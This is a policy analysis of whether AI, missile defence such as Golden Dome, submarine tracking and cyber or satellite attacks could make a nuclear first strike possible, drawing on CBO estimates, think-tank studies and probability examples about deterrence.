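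Suppose an attacker uses a new tracking system to target ten submarines. There is an 80 percent chance that the system works as designed, which gives the attacker a 99 percent chance of destroying each submarine. There is a 20 percent chance that the defender has a decoy that cuts this to 50 percent. On average, the attacker has an 89 percent chance against each submarine. If the outcomes were independent, the attacker would have about a 32 percent chance of destroying all ten, and five or more would survive in only about 0.2 percent of attacks. But the same decoy would protect all ten submarines, so the outcomes are linked. This raises the chance of destroying all ten to 72 percent, but it also raises the chance that five or more survive to about 12 percent.

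Shared causes thus make both complete success and complete failure more likely. A government that looked only at the average would misjudge the chances of both. Peacetime trials could reduce this uncertainty only if the defender used its best decoys then, and it has strong reasons not to.

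## Could missile defence and a large lead in AI make a disarming attack possible?

An attacker that failed to destroy one submarine might still escape retaliation if it could shoot down the submarine's missiles. No country can do this reliably today, and current American plans would not make it possible against Russia or China. The main argument that this could change is that AI might make weapons much cheaper for one country than for its rivals. Cheaper weapons would help an attacker, but probably not enough to escape retaliation, unless AI progress were so fast that the rival had no time to respond.

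### How interception works

A long-range ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Its rocket burns for the first three to five minutes, known as the boost phase. During this phase, satellites can easily detect the flame, and one hit destroys every warhead on board. But an interceptor has to be close to the launch site to arrive in time, and many Russian and Chinese launch sites are deep inland.

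In the midcourse phase, the warheads separate from the rocket and coast through space at about 20 times the speed of sound. This is the longest part of the flight, so the defender has more time, but the missile can release decoys along with the warheads. Without air resistance, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. A good decoy also imitates the warhead's heat and radar echo.

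In the terminal phase, the air slows the light decoys and the real warheads pull ahead. By then the defender has about a minute left, and each battery can protect only the area around it. Israel's Iron Dome has a good record, but it protects small areas from short-range rockets. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that they expect AI to help predict a missile's path and tell warheads from decoys. But the software would need reliable data on enemy decoys, and a rival could hide that data or stage misleading missile tests to corrupt it.

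The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, based in Alaska and California, which attack in the midcourse phase. Even a moderate-sized attack would overwhelm them, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale, gives each interceptor a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If the misses were independent, firing four interceptors at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to about 96 percent. That would use up all 44 interceptors on 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 percent, even with no decoys.

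### Why interceptors in orbit need to be so numerous

Interceptors would have to be stationed in space to hit missiles in the boost phase deep inside Russia or China. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces this idea to BAMBI, an American programme of 1961. It describes current plans as more or less the same as Brilliant Pebbles, a design from the Reagan administration's Strategic Defense Initiative. Each Brilliant Pebbles satellite would have carried both an interceptor and a sensor, so it could have found its target without other satellites.

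A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and is within reach of any one launch site for only a few minutes at a time. The defender therefore needs a great many satellites to keep a few within reach of the site at every moment.

In *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of government plans for Congress, describes a hypothetical system that can fire two interceptors at each of ten missiles launched together. Keeping the necessary 20 interceptors in position at all times requires 7,800 in orbit, or 390 for each one in position.

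TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the satellites would have to fly only 300 to 500 kilometres up, where traces of air would drag them down within about five years. The United States would therefore need to launch nearly 1,600 replacements a year, and roughly 30,000 satellites over 20 years. At an average of $22 million per satellite, plus operating costs, the space layer would cost $743 billion. A further fall in launch prices would save little, because CBO already assumes cheaper rockets than today's and launches still account for less than 5 percent of the total.

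By these figures, the United States would need another 780 satellites, at an initial cost of about $17 billion, for each missile an enemy added to its salvo. It would need fewer if the missiles came from sites far apart, because satellites out of reach of one site may be within reach of another. It would also need fewer if the enemy fired its missiles over an hour instead of all at once, because new satellites would keep arriving overhead.

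### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a defence against missile attacks of every kind, including those by Russia and China. The stated aim of the programme, now called Golden Dome, has since become narrower. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it was giving priority to defence against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". Decapitation here means a surprise attack on national leaders. The Pentagon plans to link existing defences for this purpose by 2028, and to add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons in a second stage due by 2035.

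Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while CBO estimates $1.2 trillion over 20. The two figures probably describe different systems. CBO priced a system that would meet the requirements in the president's order, because the Pentagon had refused to brief it on the actual design. CBO suggests that the Pentagon is planning something smaller, or expects part of the money to come from other budgets. Defense One (2026) reports that CBO's estimate drops to $448 billion without the space-based interceptors.

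CBO says Russia or China could overwhelm even the $1.2 trillion version with the forces they already have. It designed the system's space layer to handle a single wave of ten missiles from a country such as North Korea. Winter-Levy cites a much higher estimate, about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, for a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not an arsenal as large as Russia's.

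Congress has not settled how to fund Golden Dome. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion in one-off funding for 2027 and only $398 million through the regular budget. Republican-led Senate appropriators said this method threatened the programme's success. Their draft bill would instead add $9.4 billion to the regular budget and require an independent cost estimate within 90 days of enactment. *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that the programme's deputy director is unconcerned because all the money from 2026 is already committed. The goal is still a first working capability by the summer of 2028. Officials say the command software has passed several tests, but they have released few details.

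The space-based interceptors are the part of Golden Dome that matters most for a disarming attack, and the United States may never build them. Guetlein has told Congress that boost-phase interceptors will not go into production unless they are affordable. In August 2026, he announced that 12 contractors had passed ground tests. In the next stage, which begins in 2027, they must launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space, and each team that succeeds will win $126 million.

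### What hypersonic weapons change

Russia and China can also respond to missile defences with hypersonic weapons. "Hypersonic" means faster than Mach 5, or five times the speed of sound, but every ballistic missile with a range of more than a few hundred kilometres also flies that fast. Tracy's *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* explains that lift distinguishes hypersonic weapons from ballistic missiles. A boost-glide missile climbs on a rocket and then glides through the atmosphere without power. A hypersonic cruise missile has an engine that takes in air, and present fuels limit it to about Mach 10. Lift allows both kinds to manoeuvre, but doing so considerably reduces their speed and range.

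Gliding helps a warhead get past the American interceptors in Alaska and California, which hit their targets in space, because a glider spends most of its flight at lower altitudes. Ground radars also detect a glider later than they would a warhead on a high arc. But a glider does not necessarily arrive sooner than a ballistic missile. Pimpale notes that a ballistic missile fired from a submarine on a low path can cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, an average speed of nearly Mach 10. By comparison, Russia claims Mach 9 for its Tsirkon cruise missile.

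Ukraine has shot down some hypersonic missiles, although Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said there was no defence against them. In May 2023, Ukrainian crews used an American Patriot battery to shoot down a Kinzhal, a Russian missile usually described as hypersonic, and later that month they stopped a volley of six. Their interceptors were of a type that dates from the late 1990s. Ukraine has since reportedly succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts to intercept Kinzhals, and by the end of 2024 it had reportedly stopped slightly more than a third of the Tsirkons fired at it.

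Tracy concludes that hypersonic missiles have turned out to be fairly ordinary weapons. That is reasonable for missiles with conventional warheads, although most of them still got through. If they carried nuclear warheads, stopping a third of them would not save a city. But Russia and China can already overwhelm American defences with ballistic missiles, so hypersonic weapons mainly serve nuclear deterrence as insurance against better defences in future.

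### How many warheads would get through

Suppose that 50 warheads survive a first strike and the victim launches them all. If the attacker has a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, five get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 50 is about half a percent (0.9^50). If the chance of stopping each one is 99 percent, the chance of stopping all 50 is about 60 percent.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance that none of 5 gets through | Chance that none of 50 gets through | Chance that none of 100 gets through |
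|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 95.1% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

A single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. A defence with a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead would have only about a 13 percent chance of stopping all 200.

An attacker can improve its odds by firing more than one interceptor at each warhead. Two independent shots with a 90 percent chance each give a 99 percent chance of a hit, which would take 100 interceptors for 50 warheads. With today's 55 percent, it would take six shots at each warhead, or 300 interceptors. Decoys would greatly increase these numbers. If each of the 50 warheads travels with nine decoys that the attacker can't tell apart from it, there are 500 objects to hit. An attacker with 100 interceptors would then aim only about ten of them at real warheads and, with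 a 90 percent chance per shot, destroy about nine, leaving about 41 to arrive. If the decoys are good, the shots are also unlikely to be independent.

Missile defence is much more useful against what is left of an arsenal after a first strike than against a full attack. A defence that could stop 50 warheads would hardly weaken an attack with the 1,550 that New START allowed each side. But if a first strike destroyed 97 percent of those, only about 47 would be left, and the defence could stop them all. This gives Russia and China a reason to treat American missile defence as part of a possible first strike, whatever its stated purpose.

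Strategists also disagree about how many retaliatory warheads an attacker could accept getting through its defences. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, most academics hold that a state gains nothing meaningful by destroying 90 percent of an enemy's weapons, since the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. They describe the other view, damage limitation, as long-standing US government policy, whose supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Tan's condition for a first strike gives the gain needed to justify an attack. With an attack cost of 1 and damage of 100 if even one warhead gets through, raising the chance of intercepting each of 50 warheads from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts that gain from about 19,500 to about 67. A leader who would accept the loss of a few cities would need a gain much smaller than 19,500 even with the weaker defence.

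### The argument that AI could make it affordable

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large lead in AI could bring a disarming attack within reach. Wohlstetter had listed six hurdles for a country trying to retaliate. Pimpale lists six requirements for a country trying to prevent retaliation:

- Keep the enemy from launching on warning, either by striking very fast or by disabling its warning system.
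- Find all its submarines and destroy them within minutes.
- Find and destroy its mobile launchers.
- Destroy its silos, which takes almost a direct hit on each.
- Shoot down the missiles that survive.
- Overcome the nuclear taboo, the moral reluctance of leaders to use these weapons.

The attacker has to meet all six conditions at once, although a good missile defence makes up for some failures elsewhere. Pimpale thinks the obstacle has always been cost, since none of the six is physically impossible.

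The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of one more weapon with the price of neutralising it. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender spends ten dollars for every dollar its enemy spends and loses the arms race. But if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would win.

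Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. Much of the price of a rocket or satellite goes to engineers, lawyers and administrators, whose work AI could do. At the American rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development account for 28 to 48 percent of spending, and sales and administration for another 21 to 22 percent. Military products cost even more because of the paperwork they require and the shortage of workers with security clearances. An AI system would need clearance only once, and the country could then run any number of copies.

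With costs that low, the leading country could pursue several huge projects at once. Radar and lidar satellites would look for submarines and launchers, and underwater drones would follow the submarines. Pimpale's longer article proposes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, plus thousands more on the ground. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to consider an attack. The whole effort would take an estimated two to five years once the country had a sufficient lead.

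### Would costs fall far enough?

The two companies' accounts do not show how costs could fall tenfold. Even if AI did all the research, development and administration at no cost, spending would fall by about half at one company and a little over two-thirds at the other. For total spending to fall to a tenth, the cost of producing and launching the rockets would also have to fall to between a third and a fifth of its present level.

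Pimpale expects savings on components too, because their price includes a great deal of design and testing. A star tracker, the instrument a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may be worth only a few thousand. Further savings are therefore plausible, but Pimpale acknowledges that beyond a certain point the time needed for physical experiments would limit progress, however capable the AI became.

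A tenfold reduction would also fall short of the one in the illustration, where the interceptor's price drops a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would leave the interceptor at $1 million, the same price as the missile. In CBO's system, the same cut would lower the cost of matching each additional missile in a salvo from about $17 billion to $1.7 billion, still far more than a missile costs.

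A country that strikes first, however, needs only enough interceptors for the missiles that survive its attack. By CBO's ratio, about 256 of Pimpale's 100,000 orbiting interceptors would be in position at any moment, enough to shoot twice at 128 missiles. At a tenth of CBO's price, the satellites would cost $220 billion to build and $44 billion a year to replace, which the United States could afford. If its first strike had left only a few dozen missiles, the interceptors could shoot at all of them, although some missiles would still get through.

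The enemy could respond by launching its surviving missiles together. A submarine firing 20 missiles at once would take up the capacity of 15,600 satellites, and seven doing so from the same area would exceed the capacity of all 100,000. The enemy could also use weapons that missile defence cannot stop, although these are slower and less reliable than missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles to a port, and Winter-Levy points out that a state could smuggle nuclear devices into enemy territory before a war.

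### Could the attacker find and hit everything?

Cheaper satellites would not overcome the physical limits that keep radar and lidar from finding submarines reliably. Pimpale's argument is stronger for mobile launchers, because finding them depends more on the number of satellites.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that a country could protect its launchers with simple measures, such as hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers, or driving the real ones faster so that the attacker has to search a larger area. None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's. Citing the RAND researcher Edward Geist, Lalwani adds that AI could improve military deception.

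Pimpale's longer article avoids much of this problem by assuming a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a handful of submarines at sea, so most of the targets are in known places. This is the most dangerous version of the scenario. The obvious remedy is for Russia and China to keep more launchers and submarines on the move at all times, especially once a rival starts putting tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit. That would cost a lot and increase the risk of accidents, but it would take much less time than building a missile defence.

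In Pimpale's scenario, the attacker relies on speed to destroy silos before the enemy can launch on warning. Missiles fired from submarines near the enemy's coast could reach inland targets in less than 10 minutes, while the enemy's leaders would need 15 or more to assess the attack and order a response. But the attacker would have to gather enough submarines near the coast without alarming anyone, and its missiles would take longer to reach silos far inland. Pimpale thinks hackers are unlikely to disable warning systems outright, though they might cause confusion or delay.

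Smaller warheads would also have to be extremely accurate. The radius of destruction shrinks with the cube root of explosive power, so a warhead with a hundredth of the power has to land between four and five times as close to the silo. Pimpale expects average errors to fall to a few metres, which would be enough. It is much harder to say whether fewer deaths would make leaders willing to attack. Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because American leaders did not want to start another war and thought the public would not tolerate an attack. That precedent is imperfect because the early American arsenal was small.

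### Would a leader trust the AI?

Lalwani asks how a president would respond if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100 percent certainty. To accept this, the president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy and deception, including ones that China was saving for a war. Nobody could fully test the claim without launching the attack. Winter-Levy calls launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on such a belief "a huge gamble".

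Suppose the system's estimate of the chance of success is 99 percent, and the president thinks there is one chance in five that the system is wrong in a way that would make the attack fail. The chance of success is then about 79 percent. Under Tan's condition, with damage of 100 and an attack cost of 1, the gain needed to justify the attack rises from about 2 to about 28. A more capable AI would help only as far as it gave the president better reasons to trust it.

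This is a strong argument against attacking when a leader is under no pressure to do so. It is weaker in a crisis, when the leader may believe that the enemy is about to strike and that waiting is even more dangerous than attacking. It also does not rule out an attack by a leader who is overconfident or who hears only from advisers who trust the system.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also accept that very fast AI progress could change their conclusion. If one country turns progress in AI into a military advantage faster than its rivals adapt, the rivals go through periods of vulnerability. This could happen because AI systems improve from below human ability to far above it within months, or because a government reacts slowly. An improvement in software that analyses existing intelligence data would be especially hard to counter, since a rival might not know it had happened, whereas it could see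 new interceptors and satellites being deployed.

They expect some obstacles to remain. Even superhuman AI would have to obey the laws of physics, and armed forces would need time to test new systems, revise their plans and train people to use them. Winter-Levy thinks no one can know how long this would take.

### How large a lead would it take?

In the longer article, Pimpale estimates the American lead over China in AI at about seven months in 2026, and warns that it could easily reverse because China has greater industrial capacity for building chips and powering data centres. Pimpale is very unsure which country will end up ahead, but thinks it fairly likely that one of them eventually will.

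Seven months is short compared with the time it takes to build weapons. Let T be the time the attacker needs to build its new forces, C the time the defender needs to counter them, and L the attacker's lead in AI. If the defender can't start until its own AI catches up, it will be ready after L + C. The attacker therefore gets an opportunity only if

L > T − C

If T is two years, Pimpale's shortest estimate, and C is one year, the lead has to be more than a year. If T is five years and C is still one, the lead has to be more than four years. A seven-month lead is too short in both cases. It would be just enough if T were two years and C were 18 months, but the opportunity would last only a month. The defender can also start on simple measures such as decoys and netting as soon as it sees what its rival is building, without waiting for better AI.

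A seven-month lead would matter more if AI research sped up. At ten times the speed, seven months would contain nearly six years of progress at the old rate. Pimpale thinks a lead could also grow, because a country with better AI can use it to improve its AI faster, and because secrecy may stop ideas from passing between laboratories as freely as they do now. Progress on software has already been faster than the longer article forecast. It expected AI to handle tasks of several days by the early 2030s, but the best models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A lead in AI models would become a lead in weapons only after similar progress in designing and manufacturing missiles.

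### Why belief alone can be dangerous

Governments can't wait to see whether a rival's plans succeed, because new submarines and missiles take many years to build. Pimpale expects states that fear for their deterrent to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time allowed for decisions and rely more on launch on warning. They might also threaten one another's satellites, or sabotage the rival's AI projects while the gap was still small. Trinkunas and Lin add that a state might plan to strike first, or give field commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in case they lose contact with their leaders. States could take any of these steps based on a forecast that later proved wrong.

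Many of the measures that protect a country's ability to retaliate also make accidents more likely, which could increase the risk of a nuclear war that nobody wanted. Winter-Levy's examples of these measures are driving launchers faster, using radios less to avoid detection, and giving junior officers authority to launch.

CBO similarly says that the strategic effects of missile defence depend on how well an adversary thinks it works and how the adversary responds. Russia and China might build more missiles even though they could already overwhelm the system. Supporters of Golden Dome dispute that it would be the cause of such a build-up. A speaker in CSIS's *Golden Dome and Strategic Stability* calls it overdue and stabilising, and blames Russian and Chinese weapons programmes for the instability. A defence limited to stopping a small surprise attack on national leaders could reduce the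 pressure on them to launch on warning. But it would be hard to convince a rival that the system will remain limited, because the same factories could build many more interceptors.

A treaty could in principle limit interceptors, satellites or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would accept one, because only the country that was behind would benefit. But the leading country might have reason to agree if it was unsure of keeping its lead or feared what a frightened rival would do.

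Tracy's study of hypersonic missiles suggests another reason for concern. Fear of those missiles subsided after Ukraine faced them in battle and shot some down. A system for disarming a nuclear power would never have a comparable test short of nuclear war, so exaggerated belief in it could last for many years.

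## Could attacks on computers and satellites break nuclear command?

An attacker that can't find or shoot down every missile might instead try to stop the order to launch them. No public evidence suggests that hackers or anti-satellite weapons could permanently block a major nuclear power's launch orders. But they could delay an order, corrupt the information behind it, or convince a government that a disarming attack had begun. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider points out in Texas National Security Review's podcast interview *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026) that no cyberattack has yet led a state to use nuclear weapons. Evidence about the risk therefore has to come from ordinary hacking, war games and conventional conflicts.

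### From warning to launch

The American command system is the best documented. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) summarises a 2011 military manual that covers missile warning. Some of the equipment has since changed, but Hayes considers the basic design still relevant.

Satellites detect the heat of a missile's rocket soon after launch. Ground stations separate this signal from noise such as solar glare or the northern lights, and work out whether the missile threatens North America. Later in the flight, radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and the continental United States can detect the missile itself. Comparing infrared satellite data with radar data helps prevent false alarms, because a fault in one kind of sensor is unlikely to produce a matching signal in the other. The head of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air-defence command, then assesses whether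 North America is under attack and warns both governments. If the president decides to retaliate, the order has to reach crews in missile silos, bombers and submarines by radio, satellite or cable.

Much of the warning system has a backup. A second ground site can take over from the one that processes the satellite data. Warning messages travel over both a fast everyday link and a slower one built to survive an attack, so losing the fast link delays a warning but doesn't stop it. If all the data links fail, staff can pass on reports by voice.

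In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) divide the nuclear command system into four parts that an attacker might disrupt: the sensors, the command posts, the weapons, and the networks that connect them. They cite a 2015 audit of the American system that still found "known capability gaps or deficiencies", and they expect other countries to have similar or worse problems.

### Why the layout of the network matters

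In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) argues that the harm a cyberattack can do depends heavily on the structure of the network it targets. She draws on percolation theory, which describes how networks break apart as they lose nodes. A network with many small nodes and many routes between them, such as the internet, can lose many nodes at random and still work. A network with a few large hubs is more efficient and easier to control, but losing one or two hubs can bring it down.

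For example, if a command post has three independent links to a missile base, and each has a 20 percent chance of failing during an attack, the chance that all three fail is less than 1 percent. If all three pass through one data centre that has a 5 percent chance of failing, the chance of losing contact rises to almost 6 percent. Adding a fourth link through the same data centre would make hardly any difference.

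American missile warning once depended on a few satellites. It now uses many kinds of sensors, each of which would require a different method of attack, but their data flow into a small number of processing centres. Command posts are deliberately few, because having fewer places that can issue a launch order lowers the risk of an unauthorised one. Schneider considers these posts the hardest targets to hack and the most dangerous to lose.

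She also links the layout to three ways nuclear weapons might come to be used. Deliberate use is part of a strategy. Inadvertent escalation happens when someone takes a deliberate action, such as a conventional attack, without foreseeing the result. Accidental use happens without anyone choosing it.

| | Few large hubs, few links | Many small nodes, many links |
|---|---|---|
| Network shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
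| Network for nuclear forces only | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

A first strike is more tempting when a command network serves only nuclear forces and depends on a few hubs, because the attacker knows what to hit and what the damage will achieve. With a complex network, the attacker can't be sure of either, but the network's own operators may not understand how it fails. These are hypotheses, and they have never been tested in a nuclear war.

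Schneider thinks the most likely and most dangerous operations would corrupt data. As a lieutenant on watch in South Korea in the early 2000s, she had to warn a general if North Korean forces seemed to be coming south. When a suspicious track appeared, a more experienced colleague explained that certain sensors tended to malfunction at that time of day. She could ignore those sensors and trust the rest. She says that with today's far larger number of sensors, she would have to believe everything or nothing.

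### Why a secret cyberweapon makes a poor threat

A government can show its missiles to an enemy without making them less dangerous, but if it reveals a way into the enemy's command network, the enemy can close it. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that such capabilities are better for fighting a war than for deterring one, because an enemy has to know about a weapon to be deterred by it.

This secrecy is dangerous in a crisis. Suppose country A has secretly broken into country B's command system and believes a first strike would now have a 70 percent chance of preventing retaliation. B doesn't know this and puts the chance at 5 percent. If damage from retaliation is 100 and the attack cost is 1, then under Tan's condition for a first strike, A needs a gain of about 44 to justify attacking, but B thinks A needs 1,920. So B may refuse to back down in a dispute that A already considers worth a nuclear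 strike.

Gartzke and Lindsay describe a possible Cold War precedent. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents about Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet military command. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that the disruption would have been pointless without an immediate attack on Soviet nuclear forces. Otherwise, the Soviet Union would have expected an attack and restored its communications, making much of the American intelligence and technique useless for a second attempt.

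A state can still gain some deterrent value from a general reputation for hacking. Trinkunas and Lin note that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. Such statements advertise skill without revealing a particular vulnerability, but they also give rivals a reason to suspect the United States whenever their systems fail.

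### When a government finds an intruder

Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that a government could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under cyberattack merely because it believed its opponent was very skilled. A false report of incoming missiles is exposed when none land, but a false suspicion of hidden code can last much longer because a failed search doesn't prove that the code isn't there.

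A state that finds real code in its nuclear command systems may still not know whether the code is meant for spying or for attack. Nuclear powers have good reasons to spy on one another's forces, including to check that no attack is coming. But engineers may need longer to work out what the code does than leaders have to decide. Even if the code can only copy information, the flaw that let it in could also let in destructive code. The code might also have spread by accident from a conventional military network, or come from a third country.

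In a crisis, officials are likely to assume the worst about any of this. Operators might even blame hackers for a worn-out component, especially if they would otherwise be held responsible for the failure. A government that feared losing contact with its forces might give field commanders authority to launch. It might also remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised launches, in case hackers used them to block authorised ones.

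Acton thinks it is fanciful to imagine a "kill switch" that permanently shuts down an enemy's nuclear command, because nuclear powers probably have several communication systems and could find non-electronic ways to pass on an order if they had time. At best, an attacker would have a "pause button" and would need to destroy the enemy's weapons before the pause ended. Russian experts disagree about the danger. Three, including a former general in the missile forces, have written that their country's isolated command systems are probably not vulnerable to cyberattack, while another says cyberweapons are probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats.

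War games give some evidence on how people might react. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game with 580 players to test whether uncertainty about cyberattacks leads to escalation or restraint. Schneider told the Texas National Security Review that uncertainty in her games made players anxious and confused but also slowed them down. Players with their own cyber capabilities became more confident, and she now thinks this confidence is the greater danger.

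That view is in some tension with her essay, which emphasizes accidents caused by corrupted data most. In the interview she calls deliberate escalation the most likely path to war, because there are few historical examples of the other two. Players in a game know that no warheads are coming, so their restraint is limited evidence of how real leaders would act. Still, the games are evidence against the common assumption that confusion about a cyberattack leads directly to a first strike.

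### AI and the search for software flaws

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that is very good at finding software flaws. According to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), it helped find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser. An earlier Claude model had found 22, 14 of them highly severe. Nobody disclosed how many of the 271 were serious. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a shift from separate break-ins to continuous, large-scale discovery of flaws, and notes that other companies' models are acquiring similar abilities.

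These results show that AI can find many flaws in widely used software. No public result shows an AI system breaking into a nuclear command network, which would be a very different task. Firefox's code is public, whereas a command system's code is secret. Many command systems also have no connection to the internet. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence* warns that this protects them less than it used to, because they increasingly depend on other digital systems. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* describes gaining remote access and covert control as extremely difficult. An intruder would also have to predict the effect of an attack without testing it on the real system.

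Defenders can use the same AI, and they have the source code. If a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker finds 10 percent of them while the defender independently finds and repairs 50 percent, the attacker has five usable flaws on average. If AI raises those figures to 50 and 90 percent, the attacker still has five. But if the defender repairs only half the flaws it finds, the attacker's usable flaws rise from about 8 before AI to about 28 after it.

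The speed of repairs may matter more than which side has the better AI model. Repairs to nuclear systems are likely to be slow, because engineers must check that each fix hasn't created a new fault. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) reports that the United States is replacing old analogue parts of its command system with digital ones, which makes the system faster and more resilient but creates new vulnerabilities.

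Better defence could both strengthen and weaken deterrence. An attacker could no longer count on a secret flaw staying open for years, so it would have less confidence in any disarming attack that relied on one. But in a crisis, it might feel pressure to use the flaw before the defender found it.

### A satellite with two jobs

Nuclear and conventional forces often share sensors, communications, bases or missiles. Strategists call this entanglement. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) explains how it could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one even if neither side wanted that.

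In a conventional war between the United States and China, American defences might shoot down many of China's non-nuclear missiles, relying on early-warning satellites to detect the launches. China might then attack one of these satellites with a non-nuclear weapon so that more of its missiles would get through. The attack would kill nobody, and China would see it as an ordinary act of war.

But the United States uses the same satellite to detect nuclear missiles heading for its own cities. American leaders might conclude that China had disabled it to prepare for a nuclear attack, an error that Acton and his colleagues call misinterpreted warning. Even if they didn't expect an immediate attack, they might fear losing their ability to find and destroy Chinese nuclear missiles later in the war.

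Either fear could lead the United States to threaten nuclear use or to bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside China. China might then disperse its mobile nuclear missiles to protect them, which the United States could mistake for preparations to launch. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration threatened to consider a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on command and warning systems. Acton (2018) argues in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* that a rival might not believe this threat, because a nuclear war would be a wildly disproportionate response to the loss of a satellite.

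How alarming the attack should be depends on how well leaders understand its possible conventional purpose. Suppose they start with a 2 percent estimate that China is preparing a nuclear strike. They think China would be 90 percent likely to attack the satellite if it were preparing one, and 30 percent likely if it were fighting only a conventional war. After the attack, their estimate should rise to about 6 percent. If the satellite had no conventional use, the chance of an attack in a conventional war might be only 1 percent, and their estimate should jump to about 65 percent. Using the satellite for both nuclear and conventional missions makes an attack on it much more likely but much weaker evidence of a coming nuclear strike. The danger is greatest when leaders think a shared satellite has only a nuclear role, because an attack is then more likely and they would overestimate the chance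 of a nuclear strike.

This supports teaching leaders about the problem before a war, the simplest remedy Acton and his colleagues propose. Separating nuclear and conventional forces would be expensive, and China may not want to separate them, because entanglement may discourage American attacks on its conventional missiles.

According to Russia Matters' *Entanglement*, losing its warning satellites might lead Russia to begin its missile launch sequence, but it would probably not launch until ground radars had confirmed an attack or been destroyed.

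Critics think the argument exaggerates the risk. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* points out that states have attacked systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without causing a nuclear war, and that entanglement can deter attacks by making them seem too risky. The war in Ukraine supports the first point. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024 and destroyed or damaged several nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia had little reason to think that Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, was preparing a disarming attack, and it would have found an American strike on the same targets far more alarming.

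### Protecting satellites by having more of them

China in 2007 and India in 2019 each used a missile to destroy one of its own satellites in low orbit. The most important warning and communication satellites are much higher, many of them about 36,000 kilometres up. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, reports that Russia and China are developing weapons that could physically strike satellites at such heights. Russia was also working on ground-based lasers against American warning satellites.

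In 2018 Acton expected the United States to eventually rely on six satellites for warning of a nuclear attack and four for communicating with its nuclear forces, with some aircraft and ground stations as backup. General William Shelton, who then led the US Air Force's Space Command, had said in 2014 that losing a single warning satellite could leave a gap in the coverage of enemy launch sites. Acton proposed placing 20 or 30 small warning sensors on satellites built for other purposes. Six successful attacks could destroy all six dedicated satellites but only a fifth of 30 small sensors. Each sensor would be less capable than a dedicated satellite, but losing one would matter less and cause less alarm.

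In *Orbital Vigilance*, Stone (2022) similarly recommends spreading missile-warning satellites across several kinds of orbit, so that no single type of weapon can reach them all. Trinkunas and Lin suggest using large numbers of very small satellites as backups.

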